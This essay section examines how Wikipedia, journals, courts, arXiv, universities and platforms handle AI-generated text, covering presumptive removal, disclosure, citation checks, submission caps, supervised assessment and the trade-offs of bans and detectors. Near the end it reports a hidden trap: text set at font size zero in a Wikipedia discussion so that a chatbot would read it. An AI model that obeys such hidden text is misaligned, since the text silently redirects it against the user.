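### Who has to do the checking

Another guideline applies after editors have established that someone has a history of AI use. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, they may then undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. They can do this only in one of these situations:

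- Administrators have blocked the person for AI use.
- The person has become inactive.
- The person has disclosed the AI use and agreed to the cleanup.
- Editors have agreed on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate.

A blocked editor must first have time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of other edits that were very likely AI-generated. Edits from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, would almost never qualify.

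Anyone may restore the removed text by taking responsibility for it. That person has to check that the sources are reliable and support the content, decide whether the content belongs in the article, and fix any problems with tone or copyright. If the suspected AI user is an article's only significant contributor, editors can propose deleting the whole article. An uninvolved administrator reviews the case after five days, and a deleted article can be restored if someone does these checks.

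Suppose an account has added 200 passages and each takes half an hour to check. Reviewing them all would take volunteers 100 hours. With presumptive removal, they can undo all 200 in much less time, and someone who wants ten back spends five hours checking those. But accurate passages disappear too, until somebody restores them.

This rule uses evidence of origin to decide who has to check the text. An AI-written passage can return once a person has verified it and reworked it where necessary. This is somewhat at odds with a ban on AI-written content, but it suits an encyclopedia whose main goal is accuracy.

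The table separates what editors need to show about AI from what they need to show about the text.

| Rule | About AI | About the text |
|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion | Unmistakable signs that AI wrote the page | Nothing more, though two of the three signs listed in November 2025 concerned citations |
| Ban on generating or rewriting | A model did more than the exceptions allow | Nothing |
| Presumptive removal | A history of AI use, and edits that fit it | Nothing |
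| Restoring removed text | Nothing | It complies with the content policies |
| Ordinary sourcing policies | Nothing | The source doesn't support the claim |

The rules in the last two rows work equally well on a first draft and a tenth. Editors can correct or remove an inaccurate rewritten article without settling who wrote it, but they can remove an accurate one only by showing where it came from.

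### Disclosure

A disclosure rule requires writers to say how they used AI, so that readers or reviewers can consider it. Not every publisher has one. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* approved AI use by its opinion authors without requiring them to disclose it. Under that policy, an op-ed like Druckenmiller's doesn't need an AI label.

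Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires professional users to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that checks an AI-written report and accepts responsibility for any errors can therefore publish it without a label.

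Disclosure depends on honesty, and a penalty for admitting AI use discourages honesty. If a journal rejects every paper with declared AI use, authors who conceal it do better than those who follow the rule. Authors are more likely to declare their use truthfully if the organisation permits it and only asks them to report it. Wikipedia's rule on presumptive removal avoids part of this problem, because others cannot remove edits on the basis of an editor's disclosure of AI use unless that editor also consents.

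The question should also be narrow enough to answer. Ticking a box marked "AI-assisted" reveals very little after five rounds of rewriting. Asking writers "Did a model supply any facts, sources or conclusions that you had not found yourself?" gives a reviewer something to check. Writers should answer it again for each new version, since a model that only corrected grammar in the first round may have added a claim in the fourth.

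### Responsibility for references

Courts have shown how to penalise false references without banning AI. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then standing by those citations after the court questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

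The judge didn't need a detector to fine the lawyers, because the decisions they cited did not exist and they were responsible for the brief no matter who or what wrote it. Lawyers have kept citing invented cases since the fine, but court records can't show how many others now check their references because of such penalties.

Wikipedia's essay on large language models bases a similar duty on an informal social contract, under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A journal or encyclopedia could turn that duty into a rule such as this:

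> Whoever submits an article must be able to quote the passage that supports each claim. A reviewer may choose any five citations to check. If two or more fail, the reviewer may return the article without further comment.

An article will fail this check about 95% of the time if two-thirds of its citations are bad, and about 2% of the time if only 5% are. In the WikiCrow comparison, about a quarter of the citations in human-written Wikipedia articles were bad, and an article with that rate would fail 37% of the time. An organisation should therefore test the threshold on articles it has already accepted, so that it knows in advance how many human-written articles it will send back.

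The rule should cover real sources that don't support the claim as well as invented ones. Wiki Education's review found the first problem much more often. Returning an article "without further comment" also gives the submitter less feedback to paste into a model. This is hard on an honest beginner, so the reviewer could name the two failed citations and ask the submitter to recheck the rest.

Penalties should depend on the fault. A wrong publication year is an ordinary mistake, but a submitter who replaces one invented reference with another has shown that she isn't checking her references.

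### Limits on volume

An organisation that receives too many submissions can limit how many each person sends, without judging whether AI wrote them. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and moderators were seeing more papers that were thin and narrow in scope.

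Submissions still rose about 4%, from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October. Times Higher Education reported the record in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. October's total might have been higher without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that the cap had no effect.

A monthly cap on submissions affects only people who would have exceeded it. Suppose 35,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 1,000 people submit five each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person blocks 3,000 of those papers. If the number of people who submit one paper then grows by 15%, the total still rises to 42,250. Research groups can also avoid the cap by having different co-authors submit their papers. An honest researcher who finishes three papers in one month has to wait to submit the third.

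Repeated rewriting may get around a cap that counts only new submissions. Someone who sends one article back six times uses six reviews but only one place under the cap. A limit meant to protect reviewers should count resubmissions too, or allow fewer rounds after several citations have failed checks. It should also allow writers to correct real faults.

### Supervised work

A limit on the number of submissions is little help to a teacher, who expects an essay from every student and wants to know what each one can do. If she set a rule about whether AI may write take-home essays, she would have only a detector score and perhaps some drafts to judge whether a polished text broke it.

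The alternative is to change the assessment. The University of Sydney divides assessments into two "lanes". In the secure lane, students work under supervision, so the university can control whether they use AI. In the open lane, they may use AI, and teachers help them use it well. Grades in the secure lane don't depend on a detector, and students there don't have to prove afterwards how they wrote their work.

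Supervision takes staff time, and a supervised exam can't easily test whether a student can develop an argument over several weeks. A course can let students write at home with any tools they like, then grade a supervised discussion of the result.

### The case for a ban that editors can't fully enforce

Even without a detector, a ban can reduce AI text if people obey it. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, told Adair that Wikipedians had long frowned on AI text and that it was good to make this official. Contributors who want to follow the rules no longer have to guess what they are. Editors can act on an admission or an obvious chatbot remark left in the text without first debating whether AI use is a problem.

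A ban also makes abuse somewhat harder. Someone who could once paste in a chatbot's first answer now has to remove the obvious signs of AI writing and keep the account's behaviour plausible. The extra work is small for one article, but it may matter more to someone who wants to post hundreds.

Platforms can add a detector to such a rule. The newsletter platform Substack has used one since July 2026. A platform can judge an account by all its posts, but it has to keep false positives very rare. A false positive rate of 0.1% would still wrongly flag about 100 of every 100,000 human posts.

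A ban could succeed even if many people evade it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 160 of 1,000 contributors submit unrevised AI text. After a ban, 100 of them start writing for themselves, 20 keep submitting unrevised AI text, and 40 rewrite their AI text until the detector flags it no more often than human writing. The detector flags 99% of unrevised AI text and 1% of everything else.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
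|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 840 | 940 |
| Unrevised AI texts | 160 | 20 |
| Rewritten AI texts | 0 | 40 |
| Texts flagged | 167 | 30 |
| Flags that are right | 95% | 68% |

The amount of AI text falls by more than 60%, almost entirely because 100 people obeyed the rule. If only 10 had obeyed it, the ban would have achieved little. It is hard to establish how many people really obey a ban, because a fall in flagged text, like the one at Wiki Education, can also happen when people get better at disguising AI text.

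### The case against

The same example shows how a successful ban can make accusations less reliable. After the ban, almost a third of the flags are on text that people wrote themselves, compared with 5% before, although the detector's false-positive rate has not changed. An organisation that punishes people on a flag alone would therefore be wrong much more often after the ban.

If a rule relied on detection, nearly everyone it correctly punished would be careless. In Karr and colleagues' study of abstracts, Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that a model had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 49%, but both missed nearly all the humanized AI versions. The researchers conclude that people who use AI for honest editing are more likely to be punished than people who deliberately evade detection. Detectors did better on humanized text in some other tests, but people have an incentive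 to disguise AI text wherever a detector misses disguised text more often than polished text. Karr and colleagues recommend using a flag only together with drafting history, and punishing students only if a person also judges that they didn't put in appropriate effort.

False accusations can be hard to correct. In the forum discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which summarily dismissed the complaint, and to the Wikimedia Foundation's trust and safety team, which rejected it without giving a reason. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, and it doesn't show how common such cases are. But an organisation that bans AI text needs an appeal process that gives reasons, because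 accused people may have no way to prove that they didn't use AI.

The same editor describes a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a site culturally significant to the Modoc people of California. Its author had to deny four times that they had used AI. Someone also hid text in the discussion at font size zero, so that people would not see it but a chatbot would read it if the author pasted the discussion in. The trap caught nothing, and even if it had, it would only have shown that the author used a chatbot to answer the accusation. Someone who struggles with written English might do that without having used one for the article.

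German Wikipedia has had a similar argument about its own ban. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, some opponents said the ban would leave the encyclopedia "stuck in the past", and several thought such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority. The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy for 2025–2028 also aims to keep low-quality AI text out, but treats AI as a tool that can help authors do research and find errors. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, by contrast, told Adair that he liked the spirit of English Wikipedia's ban but didn't think it went far enough.

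A ban on AI text makes most sense for an organisation that values human authorship for its own sake and accepts that many violations will go undetected. Such an organisation should penalise people only on clear evidence, such as an admission or a consistent pattern across an account. For an organisation that only wants accuracy, the best argument for a ban is that it saves reviewers' time, since checking sources is slow. But the organisation will still need a content rule for the AI text that gets through and for the errors that people make themselves.

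### Matching the rule to the aim

| Aim | Suitable rule | Evidence needed | What repeated rewriting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate content | Submitters must supply a supporting passage for each claim and answer for false references | The text and its sources | Hides faults behind better prose, but a reviewer can still find them by checking |
| Proof of a student's own skill | Grade supervised work or a supervised discussion | What the student does under supervision | Makes take-home essays poor evidence, but has little effect on supervised work |
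| A manageable volume | Limit submissions and resubmissions, and return texts after a few failed citations | A count for each account and a small sample of citations | Adds rounds of review unless the limit counts them |
| Text written by people | Ban AI text with clear exceptions, and punish only clear cases | An admission, unmistakable signs or a pattern across an account | Removes most of the evidence, so the rule depends largely on people choosing to obey it |
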